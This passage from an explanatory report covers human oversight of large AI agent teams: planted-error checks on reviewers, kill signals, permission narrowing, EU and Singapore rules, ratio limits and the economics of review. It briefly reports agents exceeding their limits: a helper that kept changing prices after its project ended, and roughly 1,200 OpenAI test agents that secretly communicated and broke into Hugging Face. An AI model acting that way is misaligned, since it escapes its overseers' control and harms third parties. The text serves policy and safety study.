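Reid and colleagues also suggest letting automatic rules handle low-risk, easily reversed actions, so that the reviewer has time for the rest. A company can have people make some decisions themselves, so that they stay engaged and don't lose the skill.

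The company can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by planting errors in the work they review. These can be invented failures or real near misses. For a near miss, someone first works out the right answer without time pressure, and the company then checks whether reviewers find it at their normal pace. If a reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted errors in a week, the company has some evidence that six minutes per agent is enough. If the reviewer finds only nine, the company should pause some agents. Twenty errors is a small sample, so a reviewer who finds 18 could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The method also tests only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

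Three other controls deal with helpers that nobody stops. When someone shuts down a lead agent, it should signal its helpers to stop too. A crashed lead agent can't send that signal, so each helper should also have a time limit. A two-day limit would have stopped the helper that kept changing prices after its project ended, unless somebody had renewed it. A population cap limits how many helpers can run unnoticed. Reid and colleagues recommend these caps to contain the damage after something has gone wrong, so a cap set for that purpose may be much higher than the number of helpers a reviewer can handle.

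Permissions should get narrower each time an agent delegates. A lead agent that can change every customer record might let a helper change the records for one region, and that helper might allow its own helper only to read them. This reduces the risk without removing any agents, as in the earlier example of the mistaken deletions. Reid and colleagues also want the system to check an agent's authority again at every sensitive action, so that a change to its permissions takes effect even in the middle of a job. Both controls can slow the work, because a helper with too few permissions has to stop and ask for more.

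Reid and colleagues present these remedies only as controls that could in principle work, not as recommendations. The evidence for them is uneven. Anthropic's permission study showed that planted errors reveal weak reviewing, but it didn't test whether planting them regularly makes reviewers better. Caps on the number of agents are standard in several products, so vendors can build them, but that doesn't show that they help overseers catch more mistakes. None of the experiments on agent teams described so far compared a team that pauses when its reviewers fall behind with one that keeps going. This is the most important gap because the review rule depends on the pause.

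### What law and official guidance require

The best-known legal duty of human oversight is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including these duties, to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

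Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then, because it covers only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight sensitive areas, such as justice or education. The article would probably apply to an agent that decides who gets into a university, but not to 1,000 agents that write a shop's software.

Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act requires providers to make oversight possible but doesn't clearly require anyone to carry it out in full. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign competent people with the authority to act. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the deployer's duties don't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight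 measures.

Automatic kill switches and rollbacks may not suit AI agents. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has specified in advance what should trigger it, which is difficult when agents work in new situations. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has paid a supplier or emailed a customer.

Article 14 doesn't limit how many agents one person can oversee. It sets a minimum number of people only for high-risk systems that identify someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. A regulator could still argue that a person with 400 high-risk agents and six minutes a week for each isn't overseeing them effectively. Until a regulator or court decides such a case, companies have no figure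 to plan by.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale". It recommends requiring human approval at selected points instead, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. An agent should also ask for approval when it does something unusual, like choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Requests should be short and clear, and organisations should train the people who answer them and regularly audit whether this oversight still works.

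IMDA advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access, its freedom to plan its own work, and the area it can affect if it malfunctions. It does not list a limit on the number of agents per person. It says each agent should have its own identity, which the organisation may tie to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Nobody should give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty handling agents that start other agents. The law firm Baker McKenzie reports in its summary, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), that a May 2026 update added advice on multi-agent systems and automation bias.

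### Ratio rules in other fields

Regulators in other fields have set numerical limits. In 2016, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone from piloting more than one small commercial drone at a time without a waiver. Companies that stage light shows with hundreds of drones fly under such waivers. Their drones follow a flight plan prepared in advance, so the pilot has few decisions to make during the show.

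California limits a hospital nurse to two patients in intensive care and five on a general medical or surgical ward. These limits reflect how much attention each patient is likely to need, like *r* in the review rule, but an inspector can enforce them by counting nurses and patients.

A ratio would be harder to enforce for agents than for patients or drones, because agents can start other agents. A company limited to ten agents per person could also evade the limit by giving each agent ten times as much work, or by naming extra overseers who never review anything. The drone rule may be the better model, because it sets a low limit and lets operators exceed it if they can show that a larger number is safe. A company might get a waiver for its agents by showing that its reviewers still catch planted errors, or that a program checks most of the work.

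### Should governments ban large teams of agents?

Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026) that agents need a human in the loop, and that this works only with a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten". With more, he argues, neither one person nor a group of people could keep track of what the agents are doing. He also rejects relying on agents to monitor each other.

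The number is a judgement rather than a measurement, though it is close to the maximum of three to eight sessions that experienced developers said they could run. Nobody had to keep track of each of the 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean checked the result. That is an obvious objection, but Davenport has a good answer in the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its agents had accessed the data of a researcher who was close to solving the problem without AI. Lean can check that a proof is valid, but not whether the agents used somebody else's work to find it.

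Davenport's other main example, the Hugging Face incident, shows how hard a ban would be to write. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. They found a way to communicate and exchanged some 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Before the agents made contact, a law against large swarms might not have applied to them. A law based on the total number of agents a company runs would have applied, but it would also cover thousands of customer-service agents that never interact.

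Other writers would rather limit what agents can do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites Kolt's argument that human monitoring can't be an adequate solution on its own, because highly capable agents will be costly to monitor at their speed and scale. Legal scholars have also pointed out that it is odd to rely on people to monitor systems built to outperform them. AI monitors don't fully solve the problem, since they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch.

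Blycha and colleagues therefore want the responsible person to make most decisions in advance. They propose a legal registry that links each agent to a person or company, and software that checks every proposed action against written rules. The software allows an action, blocks it, forwards it or escalates it to the responsible person. They compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares, and so still decides the trades even though they happen too fast for anyone to approve.

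Under this system, one person could be responsible for many more agents than they could watch. The rules can still limit growth by specifying whether an agent may copy itself, how many generations of copies it may have, and what the whole group may do. If too many cases reach the responsible person, the system narrows what the agents may do or requires a second approver. Cancelling a lead agent's authority also cancels that of every helper below it, so a helper that misses the signal to stop still can't do anything that requires the system's permission.

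The weakness is that people have to anticipate what could go wrong. For example, an agent that sets prices could mislead customers about them while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved customers. Blycha and colleagues would have an AI evaluator compare the agent's messages to customers with the legal standard, but this brings back the problem of relying on judgement, and the evaluator may share the agent's blind spots. The researchers have not yet run their planned simulation, which would compare ways of limiting agents that copy themselves.

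Limits on consequences also have to cover the whole team. If a shop allows each of 10,000 agents to refund up to $50 a day, and they all misunderstand the refund policy in the same way, it can lose $500,000 in a day. Permissions reduce the harm each agent can do, but the shop still needs to limit total refunds, the number of agents, or both.

### Would firms with limits lose to firms without them?

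A company that limits its agents may lose business to one that doesn't. Reid and colleagues warn that fully automated arrangements, being faster and more efficient, may win out over those that keep a person involved. Companies barely consider some of the resulting harms, such as people losing control over their own lives, when they assess their own risks. Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work without people.

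Suppose two firms each have one overseer. The careful firm runs 40 agents with an hour of review each, and the fast firm runs 400 with six minutes each. Every agent earns $500 a week after costs, so the fast firm makes $180,000 a week more. Each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a disastrous mistake in any week. As before, an hour of review catches 90% of mistakes and six minutes catches 30%.

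The fast firm will have a disaster about once every 36 weeks on average, and the careful firm about once every 48 years. The fast firm is still more profitable unless each disaster costs it more than about $6.5 million. If its customers or the public bear the loss, it is more profitable however large the disaster is. It may also look better run for months before anything goes wrong.

Legal liability can change this result by making the fast firm pay for harm. Blycha and colleagues say it is an open question whether a person or company that deploys an agent should be liable for the harm it does, regardless of fault. They also point to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, which alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If courts hold companies responsible, large firms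 will have a strong reason to pay for review. A start-up with $1 million in the bank will have less reason, because it can't lose more than it has.

Limits can also help a company deploy its agents. Reid and colleagues found that many systems never get past the experimental stage because the company's own risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't characterise. They will more readily approve agents that can take only a few kinds of action. These limits rule out the open-ended tasks the company may have wanted agents for, but a limited team is still more useful to it than one it never deploys.

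Customers could also apply pressure. Blycha and colleagues want governments and companies to deal only with registered agents whose authority they can check. A firm whose agents fail that check would lose business, however fast those agents worked. This works only if enough important customers insist on it, and the first to do so may have to turn away cheaper suppliers.

A law that applies to every firm would remove the disadvantage to careful firms within one country, but firms might move their agents to another. Blycha and colleagues list this among the risks of strict licensing rules, and note that the United States has ruled out mandatory licensing for new AI models. The disadvantage is also much larger for some kinds of work. When a program can check the results, each agent needs little human review, and a careful firm can run nearly as many agents as a reckless one. A firm whose agents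 give financial advice can't rely on such checks, because a customer may not discover for years that the advice was bad, and a competitor that skips human review can keep growing in the meantime.
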